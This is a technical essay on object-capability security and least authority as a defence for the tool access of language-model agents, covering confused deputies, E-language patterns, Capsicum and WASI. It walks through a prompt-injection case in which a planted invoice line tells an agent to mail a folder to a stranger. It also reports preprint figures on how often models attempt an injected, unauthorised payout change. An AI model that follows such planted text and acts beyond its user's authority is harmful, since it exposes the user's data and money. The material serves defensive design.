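# Object capabilities and least authority for the tool access of language-model agents

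## Ambient authority, confused deputies and capabilities

Object-capability security controls access in computer systems by letting a program use a resource (a file, a mailbox, a network connection) only if it holds a reference to that resource. Holding the reference is all the permission the program needs. The reference, called a capability, must be unforgeable, which means that a program can receive it from another program that has it but cannot make one up by guessing a name or a number. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described the idea in 1966 for machines that many users shared. It is usually combined with the rule of least authority, under which a program gets only the authority its present task needs. "Capability" here does not refer to the skills of a language model, which people in AI also call capabilities.

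Capabilities are an old idea with a new use in language-model agents. In an agent, a language model reads some material and picks a next step, which other software carries out. Because these agents send mail, edit files and run programs, anyone who can mislead the model can do harm through it, and no known method reliably keeps a model from following harmful text. Capabilities limit the harm in a different way, because a request without a reference behind it fails regardless of what the model wrote or why.

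### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so other software must carry out the actions it requests. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the process. The developer lists the available operations and the format of their inputs, and the model emits a structured request for one of them. The developer's code, or Anthropic's servers for some tools, runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model reads it and emits another request or a final answer. The host is the trusted program that runs the model, receives these tool calls and carries them out. Anthropic supplies ready-made definitions for a shell and a text editor, but these tools also run inside the developer's own application.

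In a simple example, a user asks an assistant to total the invoices in one folder and mail the sum to the accountant. The host offers one tool that reads a file at a given path, one that runs shell commands and one that sends mail to a given address. The model outputs a request to list the files, then a request to read each one. One invoice, which came from outside the firm, contains an extra line with an instruction to mail the whole folder to an address the firm has never dealt with. If the model follows this instruction, it outputs a well-formed request to mail the folder to that address, and the host sends the mail.

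Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The name recalls SQL injection, in which an attacker's data runs as a database command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers this comparison misleading in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. Developers can train a model to rank instructions above data, or mark which part of its input is data, but the NCSC says all such measures try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. It proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a phrase that goes back to the 1970s compiler described below.

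*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public source code of three toolkits for building hosts: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's payments toolkit. The "capability gates" of the title are menus of tools, not unforgeable references. All three toolkits restrict by default which tools the model may call, but none checks by default whether the operator would allow a particular payment to a particular account. In a demonstration on a mock shop, LangChain received a model output that called for changing the shop's payout account to an attacker's, and its normal dispatch code made the change. The output was hard-coded, so the demonstration shows only how the host handles a bad request, not why a model would make one.

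The same preprint reports how often 27 real models emitted such calls when injections were worded to look like a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60 percent of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models in 19 percent. GPT-4o-mini attempted it in every trial and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in none. The exact gap between the tiers deserves little weight, because these are attempts in a sandbox, the averages come without confidence intervals, and the work is by one independent researcher. But a host that runs every well-formed call will carry out the unauthorised action as often as its model attempts it.

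### Who is asking, and what do they hold?

The stranger gets the invoices because the host runs under the user's account. The file system opens the file because the request comes from that account, and the mail service sends the message because the login is valid. This kind of authority is called ambient. A program has it because of who runs the program, and exercises it by naming a resource, without presenting a reference to that resource. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that a program exercises but does not select, and gives the Unix call `open()` as an example. The caller passes a file name and no credentials, and the call succeeds or fails.

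The textbook picture of access control is a table, the access matrix, with a row for each subject that may act and a column for each resource. For the office it might look like this:

| | Invoice folder | Payroll folder | Outgoing mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's account | read, write | read, write | send |
| Backup program | read | read | |

Each column of the access matrix is an access list, which is kept with a resource and names the subjects that may use it, while each row is a list of capabilities that belongs to a subject. Both kinds of list contain the same entries, and many people in computer security have concluded that the two designs are equivalent.

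Miller and colleagues disagree because access lists and capabilities point in opposite directions. An access list is attached to the resource and refers to subjects, so a program that wants the resource needs a separate way to refer to it, normally a file name or an address, which anyone can write down. A capability points from the subject to the resource, so it can both identify the resource and grant the right to use it.

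The direction of the arrows also affects who counts as a subject. Somebody has to keep access lists up to date, which is only practical if the subjects are few and stable, so real systems use accounts. If a user starts one assistant to add up invoices and another to prepare the payroll, the file system treats both as the same subject. Capability systems can treat every running instance as a separate subject. Miller and colleagues concede that the matrix also allows this for access lists, and that Butler Lampson, who introduced the matrix, suggested that processes could be subjects. They base this part of their argument on how people build access-list systems, but they consider the separation of name from right unavoidable in any such system.

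### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a problem that this separation caused about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

A compiler was kept in a directory called SYSX. Its maintainers wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler write them to a file in the same directory, (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its home directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A user who had learned that name supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the license. The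 debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

(Many retellings, that of Miller and colleagues among them, simplify this and let the compiler write the billing file as part of its proper job. The fault is the same.)

It is hard to say what the compiler should have done. It could refuse names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have a legitimate file there. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL, but the compiler would need a list of every other sensitive file too. The code was correct until somebody else granted the license. Tymshare then added a system call that let the compiler specify whose authority it was using, its own or its user's. Some programs needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed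 protection. Hardy's last written version of the rule for opening a file had fourteen "ands" and "ors".

He says the problem is that the compiler "serves two masters". It has authority from its license and from the user who runs it, but when it passes only a name to the operating system, it cannot specify which authority to use. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority to serve a request from someone who lacks that authority.

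Work on agents uses "confused deputy" in more than one way. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines **R** as the set of permitted (subject, resource) pairs, and finds a confused deputy when (user, resource) is not in **R**, (agent, resource) is in **R**, and the agent carries out the request anyway. In its example, an employee who cannot read the personnel database gets everyone's salary by asking an agent that can. The invoice case does not meet this definition, because the user may read the folder and send mail, and the party without authority is whoever wrote the invoice. Both Hardy's user and the invoice's writer supply a name and rely on someone else's authority to make it work.

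### A reference in place of a name

Hardy's remedy is to give the compiler a capability to the statistics file and have the user pass it a capability to the file that should receive the debugging output. The compiler writes to each file using its capability and never looks up a name. The user's capability both identifies the output file and grants permission to write to it. A user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no capability to pass for it, so the attack is impossible.

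*Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, illustrates both styles with two ordinary Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the program receives two strings. To open whatever files a user might name, it must be able to reach every file the user can. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens both files and passes them, already open, to the program, which needs no other access. `cat` still runs with all of the user's authority, but it doesn't need that authority for this job. Most file tools for agents work like `cp`. The model writes a path, and the host opens the file with the account's full authority.

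A host could instead keep the names and check them. Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate does this by comparing each tool call with a policy that the operator wrote in advance and that no model output can alter. It denied the payout to the attacker's account, and none of 48 hand-made attempts to bypass it succeeded. An earlier prototype had let through a payment whose amount was NaN ("not a number") because a naive comparison did not reject it. Such checks can work where the operator can list the good values, but the operator, much like Tymshare, has to extend a rule whenever there is a new tool or a new kind of argument.

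References bring a gain only if programs have no way around them. Miller and Shapiro state the conditions in what they call the object-capability model, which they find already present in Dennis and Van Horn's design. There each computation ran with a list of capabilities, each of which pointed to some object and said what the computation could do with it, and a program used a capability by giving its position in the list. In the modern version everything is an object, objects act on each other only by sending messages along references, and a message may itself carry references. An object A can then come to hold a reference in four ways:

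- Initial conditions: A already held it when the system started.
- Parenthood: A created the object, and at that moment has the only reference to it.
- Endowment: A's creator gave it the reference at birth, out of those the creator held.
- Introduction: another object that held references both to A and to the resource sent A a message with the second reference in it.

Miller and Shapiro sum this up as "only connectivity begets connectivity". It is also the basis for proofs of confinement, the property that a program can affect or inform the outside only through channels it was deliberately given. The rules hold only in a language or operating system that gives objects no other way to obtain references or affect each other. C++ does not qualify, because a program can turn an integer into a pointer. Java does not qualify either, because its global variables let objects affect each other without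 any reference between them.

An invoice fits none of the four because it is data, which in the object-capability model provides information but not access. The language model can learn a stranger's address from the extra line, but the address doesn't give it a reference to a channel that reaches the stranger.

### Permission and authority

An agent's list of tools shows its permissions, which are its direct rights to use resources. It does not show the agent's full authority, which is every effect the agent can cause, directly or through other programs that act on its requests. Miller and Shapiro give the example of Alice, who may read the password file, and Bob, who may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file even though he lacks permission.

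In current coding agents the two can differ widely. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder or reading a file of credentials, and determines which participants (the user, the model, a reviewing model) must act together to bring about each one. Plan mode in OpenCode, one of the agents, removes the main agent's ordinary file-editing tool but leaves the shell, and the same 537 outcomes remain reachable as in the normal Build mode, all without the user's participation. Plan mode in Google's Gemini CLI does remove the shell, and only 76 outcomes remain reachable, compared with 552 in its other modes.

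OpenAI's Codex shows a different pattern. Its Full Access mode reaches 599 outcomes and its two approval modes reach 597, but the model can bring about all of them alone in Full Access and only 53 percent in the approval modes. These figures count what is possible under a given configuration, not what happens in use, and a different list of outcomes would give different percentages. The risk from an injection depends on what is possible, though, because the attacker chooses which outcome to ask for.

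### The invoices under a narrow grant

Suppose now that the host gives the assistant three references instead of access to the user's whole account. The host chooses them before the model reads the first invoice, and runs only requests that go through them. The first reference lists and reads the files in the invoice folder. The second adds numbers and has no access to anything else. The third sends a short text to the accountant, whose address is fixed inside the reference, so the model can't choose the recipient. The first and third are examples of attenuation, which means deriving a weaker capability from an existing one.

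| What the model may request | With the user's ambient authority | With the three references |
|---|---|---|
| Total the invoices and mail the sum to the accountant | works | works |
| Mail the folder to the stranger | works | fails: no reference reaches the stranger |
| Read the payroll or saved passwords | works | fails |
| Change or delete invoices | works | fails: the folder reference only reads |
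| Run a downloaded program | works | fails |
| Mail the accountant a false total | works | works |
| Copy a line from an invoice, say a false bank account, into the accountant's mail | works | works |

The last column depends on the code behind the three tools. If the folder tool accepts a path that leads out of the folder, the model can read the payroll and the saved passwords after all.

The last two rows remain because an agent differs from Hardy's compiler. Once the compiler held two capabilities, its fixed code always sent statistics through one and debugging output through the other. Miller and colleagues point out that a deputy stays safe only while it keeps each authority tied to its purpose, and that a deputy that tries every capability it holds can be confused again. A model chooses which capability to use at each step, based on text that an attacker may have written. An agent's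 protection therefore comes from the capabilities the host doesn't grant. If the host added a fourth reference that could mail anyone, the injected line could steer the model to use it and send out the invoices as before.

A narrow grant limits the damage an injection can do, but the injection can still mislead the model into misusing anything the grant contains. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes an NCSC official who advises reducing the risk and impact, and says a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. If the accountant pays suppliers on the basis of that one mail, the remaining risk is a payment to the wrong account.

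## The object-capability patterns of the E language

The three references in the invoice example are small objects, each with its restriction written into its code. Programmers have built such objects since the 1970s, and a few patterns recur. This section shows them in the style of E, a programming language that began at the company Electric Communities. *Robust Composition*, Miller's doctoral dissertation (2006), explains several of these patterns in E and states what a language must rule out for them to work.

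### What the language must provide

A language needs four properties before its references can serve as capabilities. It must be memory-safe, unlike C++, and have no mutable global state, unlike Java. It must encapsulate objects, because otherwise a program that holds a read-only folder could extract the full-access folder inside it. It must also have no globally reachable devices, which are objects that connect a program to the outside world, such as the disk or the network. Python fails this last condition because any function can import the `os` module and delete the user's files, whatever arguments its caller passed.

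Miller turns the condition on devices into a rule about loading code. A loader takes a piece of code and a table that assigns a reference to each outside name in the code. Under what he calls loader isolation, the new object starts with only the references in the table. A "magic name" gives access to something without an entry in the table. Java has such names because the table cannot override some system classes, some of which provide authority. Miller considers this a more basic fault than Java's mutable static variables, which he says one could treat as the ordinary state of their class.

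Programmers cannot use Java in a capability-safe way just by avoiding static variables throughout the program, although Koepe (2019) says they can in the survey *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems*. Code without static variables can still open files through Java's standard library.

An E object consists of code and the variables that code captures from the scope where it was created. Other objects can't access these variables and can only send messages to the object. Loaded code has no shared global variables and gets outside references only from its table. Miller acknowledges that E has a few built-in names, such as `true` and `throw`, but they provide no authority.

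Joe-E is a subset of Java, which already has memory safety and private fields. Joe-E requires every static variable to be final and to hold only deeply immutable data. Its checker also rejects calls to library methods that let any caller open a file or a connection.

Hardened JavaScript builds on JavaScript's memory safety and private variables inside functions. Ordinary JavaScript doesn't safely isolate untrusted code because all code in a program shares built-in objects, such as the one that defines how arrays behave, and any script can change them. Hardened JavaScript freezes these shared objects at startup, then runs untrusted code in compartments. Each compartment has its own global object, which gives no access to files or the network unless the host adds it. Programmers also freeze their own objects before sharing them, so a recipient can't replace a method.

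E and Hardened JavaScript enforce these limits while the program runs. Some newer languages instead have the compiler track which capabilities each function uses.

### The attenuating wrapper

A plain reference provides "unconditional, full, perpetual access" to an object, as Miller and Shapiro put it. The reference has no read-only flag that a programmer could set. To grant less, the programmer writes a second object that holds the reference and offers fewer operations:

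```
makeReadOnly(folder):
    return object with
        list():      return folder.list()
        read(name):  return folder.get(name).text()
```

The assistant receives the new object and can call `list` and `read`. The variable `folder` still holds the full reference, but encapsulation prevents the assistant from accessing it.

The wrapper fails if one of its methods returns an object that allows more than the wrapper should. If `read` returned `folder.get(name)`, the assistant would receive the file object itself, along with its methods for writing and deleting. `text()` avoids this by returning only a copy of the characters.

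A wrapper can also fail later, when someone changes the object behind it. Suppose a wrapper forwards every message except `delete`. It protects the invoices until a new version of the folder adds a `truncate` method, which empties a file. A wrapper that forwards only the methods on a list would still protect them, because `truncate` isn't on the list.

### The caretaker

A wrapper restricts what a holder can do, but the holder can do it forever. Redell's doctoral thesis of 1974 described a forwarder that its creator can switch off, which capability programmers call a caretaker. In simplified form:

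```
makeCaretaker(target):
    enabled = true
    caretaker = on any message m:
        if enabled: return the result of sending m to target
        otherwise: fail
    gate = object with
        disable():  enabled = false
        enable():   enabled = true
    return caretaker, gate
```

The host gives the caretaker to the assistant and keeps the gate. The two objects share a variable, so once the host calls `gate.disable()`, every later message to the caretaker fails. The caretaker's forwarding code doesn't depend on the target's methods, so it works for a folder, a mailbox or any other object. Miller and Shapiro use a version in which revocation is permanent, because it erases the caretaker's reference to the target and the gate has no method to restore it.

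The caretaker fails if the target hands out references to itself or its parts. Suppose the assistant reaches a mailbox through a caretaker and requests the sent-mail folder. The caretaker returns the folder unchanged, so the assistant now has a direct reference to it that the gate can't revoke. A caretaker is therefore safe only when the host knows how the target behaves.

### The membrane

A membrane closes this gap by putting a caretaker around every reference that passes through it, in either direction. All of these caretakers share one switch:

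```
makeMembrane(target):
    enabled = true
    wrap(x):
        if x is data: return x
        return object that, on any message with arguments:
            if not enabled: fail
            send the message to x, with each argument wrapped
            return wrap(the result)
    gate = as for the caretaker
    return wrap(target), gate
```

If the assistant now requests the folder of sent mail, it receives a wrapped folder, and any message object it takes out of that folder is also wrapped. The membrane must wrap arguments too. The assistant might give the mailbox an object to notify when new mail arrives, and the mailbox could then send a direct reference to itself in the notification. Because the membrane wrapped the assistant's object on the way in, it also wraps whatever the mailbox sends to that object. The two sides can't get around the membrane through references they exchange across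 it, even if both try.

Data passes through unwrapped because it is only knowledge, which nobody can revoke once a program has read it. This leaves a serious gap with web services, where the right to use an account is often a secret string. If the mailbox returns such a string, the assistant still has it after the host revokes access, and can use it over any other network connection it holds.

The simple code also puts two layers of wrapping on an object that goes in through the membrane and comes back out. Miller says his short version is not yet efficient enough for practical use.

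### Sealers and unsealers

Wrappers, caretakers and membranes all give a program less authority than the reference behind them would. A sealer and its matching unsealer deliberately provide rights amplification, in which two references together permit something that neither permits alone.

Terse Systems' *Confining Capabilities* explains the idea with a tin of food and a tin opener. A program with only the tin can't get at the food, and a program with only the opener has nothing to open. With both, a program can take out the food. Ordinary objects are enough to build such a pair:

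```
makeSealerPair():
    slot = empty
    seal(contents):
        return object with
            share():  slot = contents
    unseal(box):
        slot = empty
        box.share()
        if slot is empty: fail
        take the contents out of slot and return them
    return seal, unseal
```

Anyone who holds a box can call `share`, which puts the contents into the variable `slot`, but only `unseal` can read it. A box from a different pair fills a different slot, so unsealing it fails. Whoever sealed the box already had the contents, and the box has held a reference to them ever since.

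An office could use a sealer-unsealer pair for payments. The host seals each supplier's bank details in a box and gives the boxes to the assistant, while the payment tool holds the unsealer. The assistant can choose which supplier to pay but can't read or alter an account number. It can still pass the wrong supplier's box. If the unsealer leaks, whoever gets it can open any box from that sealer that they obtain.

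Amplification also makes a grant harder to review. A reviewer has to check combinations of the assistant's references as well as each reference alone, because a sealed box and its unsealer give access to the box's contents only when held together.

### A mail object for the invoice task

The assistant in the invoice example has to mail one total to one accountant. A plain reference to the user's mail service would let it write to anyone for as long as it held the reference. The host can build something much narrower out of a wrapper and a one-way switch:

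```
makeTaskMail(mail, accountant):
    open = true
    send(text):
        if not open: fail
        if text is not a plain string of at most 200 characters: fail
        open = false
        mail.send(to: accountant, subject: "Invoice total", body: text)
        return "sent"
    close():
        open = false
    return send, close
```

The host creates this pair when the task starts. It gives `send` to the assistant and keeps `close`, which it calls when the task ends, including when the task fails or runs out of time.

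`send` sets `open` to false before it contacts the mail service, because otherwise two requests that arrive close together could both pass the check. If the mail service then fails, the assistant can't try again, and the host has to create a new pair. The code also has to check for a plain string, because an object that merely behaves like a string could produce a short text when the code measures it and a long one when the code sends it.

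`send` returns only the word "sent". Some mail libraries instead return a message object with a forwarding method, which would let the assistant forward the mail to any address.

| What an injected instruction might attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Mail a stranger, or add one as a copied recipient | fails: `send` takes only the text of the message |
| Attach the invoice folder | fails: `send` accepts only a short string |
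| Flood the accountant with messages | fails after one message |
| Send a message after the task has ended | fails: the host has called `close` |
| Use up the one message on nonsense | works, and the real total never goes out |
| Send a wrong total | works |
| Put a confidential line from an invoice into the message | works if it fits in 200 characters |

Because of the "at most once" rule, an attacker who sends the nonsense message first can prevent the correct mail from being sent. The host would at least notice, because the assistant's own call would then fail.

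The wrong total and the confidential line are harder to stop, because the assistant can send either using the permission it needs. The host could restrict the message further by accepting only a number. Totals below one million, with two decimal places, allow 100 million possible messages. This rules out sentences, but the assistant could still send an eight-digit account number or a wrong total.

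A sealer could protect the total itself. The adding tool would read the amounts from the invoice files, seal the sum in a box, and give the box to the assistant. The mail object would hold the unsealer and send only the contents of boxes from that tool, so the assistant could no longer send an invented number. But ordinary code would have to find the right amount on every invoice, which may be the job the user wanted a language model for. A supplier could also still write a false amount on its own invoice.

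### Can the holder pass it on, and can the host take it back?

In "Capability Myths Demolished", Miller and colleagues answer objections that had circulated in security research for about 20 years. One was that capabilities cannot confine a program, which they answer by explaining how references connect objects. Others concern what happens after a capability is granted.

In a 1997 paper on Java security, Wallach and colleagues argued that if two programs can exchange references, they can share their capabilities and the system can't control it. Anyone who grants a capability must therefore trust the recipient to protect it. Miller and colleagues replied that, under the rule of introduction, the assistant can't give `send` to a stranger's program if it has no reference that leads to that program.

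This works for programs that don't communicate, but not for programs that have to. Suppose the assistant works with a second agent that reads supplier websites. The assistant could pass `send` to that agent, or keep `send` and mail whatever text the agent supplies. Rules about references can't prevent the second case, because no reference is passed. The harm stays small only because the mail object allows one short message to the accountant in total, however many programs share it.

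Chander, Dean and Mitchell objected in a 2001 paper that with unforgeable references "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible". Miller and colleagues concede that nobody can take a reference away from a program that holds it. Their answer is to give the program a reference to a caretaker instead, an object that forwards requests to the real one until it is switched off. Switching off the caretaker also cuts off everyone the program shared it with, because the program never had a direct reference to share.

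Miller and colleagues think the objections come from picturing capabilities as keys. People can copy a key and give it to anyone, and a lock can't hold keys of its own, so no one can build a forwarder out of locks and keys. Both objections are correct about keys. They also apply to many of the access tokens that agents use for web services, because these tokens are strings that any program can copy after reading them.

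Miller (2003), in *Notice of New Thread*, told a mailing list that the USENIX Security conference had rejected the paper, and it appeared as a technical report. The rejection matters more for the claim that all major capability systems use object references and not keys, which rests on the authors' own reading of those systems, than for the reply on revocation, which anyone can check by running the caretaker's few lines of code.

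To use a caretaker, the host must plan for revocation before granting access, and the caretaker cannot revoke access that a program already has from another source. The caretaker also adds a step to every message, although the capability operating systems KeyKOS and EROS reduced this overhead by remembering where a chain of forwarders leads.

Caretakers also make it harder to find out who has access. In 1984 Karger and Herbert proposed giving a security officer a list of everyone with access to a compromised object. A list of direct references would include the caretaker but not the program that uses it. Miller answers that Unix has the same problem, because a process can forward requests for someone who isn't on the access list. This is a fair defence of capabilities against access lists, but the officer still has to read the forwarders' code.

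Revocation can fail across a network. If the caretaker runs on the host's machine, every message passes through that machine and revocation works. The host may prefer to avoid this detour by running the caretaker on the mail service's machine, but then a broken connection can stop the `disable()` message from arriving, and the assistant keeps its access. Miller's remedy is a dead man's switch, a gate that disables itself when it loses contact with its controller. The assistant can then keep its access only until the connection times out.

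## Capsicum and WASI

Caretakers and membranes work only in a language that prevents objects from bypassing their references. Most tools that agents use are ordinary programs in C, Python or JavaScript, and nobody is going to rewrite them in E, so the system that runs them has to enforce the restrictions. Capsicum does this in the operating system's kernel, while WebAssembly and its system interface, WASI, do it in the runtime that executes the program's code.

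### Capsicum: file descriptors as capabilities

Unix already has something close to a capability. When a program opens a file, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a small number that points to an entry in a table the kernel keeps for that process. A process can't gain an entry by inventing a number, but it can pass its descriptors to a child process or send them to another process over a local socket. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell passes `cat` a descriptor for each file.

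A process that holds descriptors can still open anything else its user can open, and a descriptor often permits more than it should. For example, a process can change a file's access permissions through a descriptor that it opened only for reading. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) fixed both problems in FreeBSD, a Unix operating system, and kept most of the existing system calls.

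A process gives up its ambient authority by calling `cap_enter`, which puts it into capability mode. It cannot leave this mode, and every process it starts from then on is in capability mode too. The kernel then refuses requests that identify a resource by a global name. FreeBSD has many global namespaces, including file paths, process numbers, network addresses, names for shared memory, and a tree of about 3,000 system settings, which a program can use to monitor the machine's network connections, for example. Capsicum permits about 30 of those settings.

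The call `fexecve` runs a program from a descriptor, but it can still use a file path, because the program file contains the path of the linker that loads it and the kernel opens that path. Watson and colleagues therefore block file paths in `namei`, the kernel function that handles every path lookup, so the rule also covers calls that use a path indirectly.

A program narrows a descriptor's rights by passing it to `cap_new` with a mask that selects which of roughly 60 rights to keep. The call returns a new descriptor that wraps the old one. If the old one was already a capability, the new rights must be a subset of its rights, so the kernel enforces attenuation. The rights are fine-grained. For example, `pread` needs only the right to read because the caller gives the position, while `read` also needs the right to seek because it uses and moves the file's current position. The kernel checks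 the mask in the function that turns a descriptor number into the kernel's own reference. Watson and colleagues changed that function so that each caller must declare which rights it needs, which let the compiler find any code they had overlooked.

A directory descriptor can stand for everything below that directory. If descriptor 4 refers to `/lib`, the calls behave as follows in capability mode:

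```
openat(4, "libc.so.7")       works
openat(4, "../etc/passwd")   fails
openat(4, "/etc/passwd")     fails
```

The 2010 design refuses every path that contains `..`, even one that would stay inside the starting directory. Two cooperating sandboxes could defeat a looser rule that stopped a lookup only when it tried to step above that directory. While one sandbox is partway through looking up a long path, the other moves the directory the lookup has reached to a different place in the tree. The remaining `..` steps then lead outside the starting directory without passing through it, so the kernel doesn't stop them. Watson and colleagues gave up some flexibility to prevent this.

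A sandboxed program sometimes needs a resource it can't reach, and a helper process outside capability mode can supply it. Capsicum's library starts the sandbox as a new process, closes every descriptor the program did not list for delegation, clears the old memory, and connects the two processes with a socket. The sandbox sends a request over the socket, and the helper either does the work or sends back a new descriptor. A file dialogue can be such a helper, which programmers call a powerbox. The user picks a file in a window that runs with the user's full authority, and the sandbox receives a descriptor for that file only. A helper that opens any path the sandbox sends would be a confused deputy, because the sandbox could use it to reach any file the helper can open.

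### Four adapted programs

Watson and colleagues adapted four programs, with very different amounts of work:

| Program | Lines added or changed | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| `tcpdump`, which prints network packets | 2 to enter capability mode, about 10 with narrower descriptors | none noticeable |
| `dhclient`, which obtains a network address | 2 | none noticeable |
| `gzip`, which compresses files | 409, about 16 percent of its source | 2.37 ms per launch |
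| Chromium, a web browser | about 100, in 4.3 million | none reported |

`tcpdump` opens its network device first and then parses packets in a loop, so the call to `cap_enter` fits just before the loop. The process still held an inherited descriptor for the user's terminal, through which compromised parsing code could have read the user's key presses, so a few more lines removed the right to read from it. Host name lookups also stopped working, because the C library opens its configuration file only at the first lookup, which now came after `cap_enter`. Switching to a resolver that sends each query to a local background program fixed this.

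Two lines of code removed `dhclient`'s access to all the global namespaces, but the process could still send arbitrary messages to the system log, modify the database of leased addresses, and use a raw network socket in many ways. Watson and colleagues describe how further changes could narrow these rights.

Sandboxing `gzip` required splitting it into parts, because the original program had no such division. The main process opens the files and gives the sandbox one descriptor to read from and one to write to. The first version ran faster than the original because of a bug. The compression level was a global variable that nobody had copied into the sandbox, so the sandbox used the wrong algorithm.

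Sandboxing Chromium with Capsicum took only 100 lines because Chromium already ran its page-rendering code in separate processes. Its sandboxes on other systems took 22,350 lines on Windows, 11,301 with Linux's seccomp, and between 200 and 605 with three other mechanisms. These totals aren't directly comparable. Most of the Windows code, for instance, forwards system calls to a trusted process. The 200 lines were a policy for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, that let every sandboxed page read all the files in `/etc`. The Capsicum sandbox was both short and strict, although Capsicum's designers chose the comparison.

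On the test machine, wrapping a descriptor took about half a microsecond longer than duplicating one. Each operation through a wrapped descriptor took about 0.06 microseconds longer, which added 10 percent to the time of a call that only inspects a file and 4 percent to that of a 10,000-byte read. Starting a separate sandbox, exchanging one message with it and shutting it down took 1.5 milliseconds. At file sizes of around 512 kilobytes, the sandboxed and unsandboxed versions of `gzip` ran within 5 percent of each other. These delays are negligible for an agent that waits seconds for its model's next step.

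None of these figures measures how many attacks the sandboxes stop. The adaptations also show a general weakness of sandboxing a program after it has started. `cap_enter` stops the process from using global names, but the process keeps the descriptors it already holds and any secrets already in its memory.

### Why a WebAssembly module has no effects of its own

WebAssembly is a binary instruction format, first made for browsers. Compilers can translate C, Rust, Go and other languages into WebAssembly modules. A module's instructions can calculate, read and write the module's own memory, and call functions, but none of them can open a file or make a system call. To reach anything outside itself, a module has to call a function that it lists as an import, and the host must supply every imported function before the module can run. This is Miller's loader isolation, with the list of imports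 in place of the loader's table.

The protection does not depend on the source language. A module's memory is a separate block, and the runtime confines the module's reads and writes to it. C++ code that turns an integer into a pointer can therefore reach only the module's own memory. A C program compiled to WebAssembly can still overrun its own buffers, and an attacker who exploits this may control everything the module does. But the attacker can affect things outside the module only through its imports. The protection assumes a correct runtime, and researchers have verified parts of some runtimes.

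The tool that adds up invoice amounts could be a module without any imports. It would receive numbers and return a number, and it could not open a file or send anything. It could still return a wrong number, and the host would need a time limit to keep it from running forever.

Most tools need at least file access. WASI defines standard imports for files, clocks, random numbers and networking, so that the same program can run on different runtimes. According to WASI's *Security*, a program starts with no access to the outside world, however much access the host process has. A Capsicum program instead starts with its user's authority and then gives it up. The WebAssembly program has no earlier, unrestricted stage in which it could have gained access to a terminal or a password.

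### Preopened directories, typed interfaces and handles

WASI has had three milestone releases, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, also known as Previews 1, 2 and 3.

WASI Preview 1 resembles Capsicum. The host opens certain directories before the module starts, and the module opens every file by starting from one of these preopened directories, which it refers to by number. According to *wasmtime-cli 2.0.0* on Docs.rs, the documentation for an old version of the Wasmtime runtime, a module can forge the numbers but not the entries in the host's table, which are the actual capabilities, as in Dennis and Van Horn's design.

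Preview 1 does not isolate the parts of a module from one another, though, so any code in the module can use any number in the table. If a tool includes a library for reading PDF files, and an attacker can exploit a bug in that library with an invoice, the attacker gets the same access to the preopened folders as the rest of the tool. The sandbox still protects the user's other files from the module.

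Preview 2, released at the end of January 2024, addresses this by building on the component model. A component packages WebAssembly code behind an interface with declared types, so it can exchange strings, lists and records with other components instead of raw bytes. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) describes how a component written in Go can call one written in Rust without sharing memory. The PDF library could be a separate component with no access to files.

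Components refer to outside resources, such as an open directory, through handles. WASI's design principles state that an instance of a component can acquire a handle only if another instance explicitly passes it one, which is the rule of introduction from the object-capability model. A component can pass a handle permanently or lend it. The borrower must release a lent handle before the call ends, so the invoice tool could lend an open file to the PDF component for one call, and the component couldn't use it afterwards. In E, the programmer would need a caretaker to limit access this way.

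Preview 2 also divides access into separate imports for files, networking, the environment, clocks and random numbers. A reviewer can check the compiled component's list of imports and conclude that a tool with no filesystem import can't read files by itself. The list does not show how much access each import will give. A component with a filesystem import may receive one folder of invoices or the whole disk, depending on what the host preopens at startup.

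WASI 0.3.0 came out on June 11, 2026. Its main purpose was to let components wait for slow operations without blocking each other. In Preview 2, a component that called another could not reliably learn when the host had data ready for the component it called. The runtime now schedules all components. Data moves through streams, and *WASI 0.3*, from the Bytecode Alliance, the group behind Wasmtime, explains that a component gives up its handle to a stream when it passes the stream to another component.

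One change affects authority. Bytecode Alliance's *Migrating from WASI 0.2 to WASI 0.3* gives the old and new calls for opening a connection, which look like this when shortened:

```
0.2:  start-connect(network: borrow<network>, remote-address)
0.3:  connect(remote-address)
```

In Preview 2, the caller had to present a handle to a network. In Preview 3, it gives only an address, and the host controls network access for the component as a whole. The right to connect is therefore ambient inside the component by Miller and colleagues' definition, because the code exercises it without selecting it. WASI's design principles allow such functions, "used sparingly", where a component does not need to tell several instances of a resource apart. The host loses no control, since it can still withhold the import or substitute a function that checks each address, but a component can no longer hold different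 network handles for different clients. The practical loss is probably small, because Preview 2 already had an import that returned a default network handle to any code that called it.

| Release | How the host grants access | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Preview 1) | entries in a table of descriptors | legacy, but with the widest runtime support |
| 0.2 (Preview 2) | typed imports and handles | stable, superseded by 0.3 |
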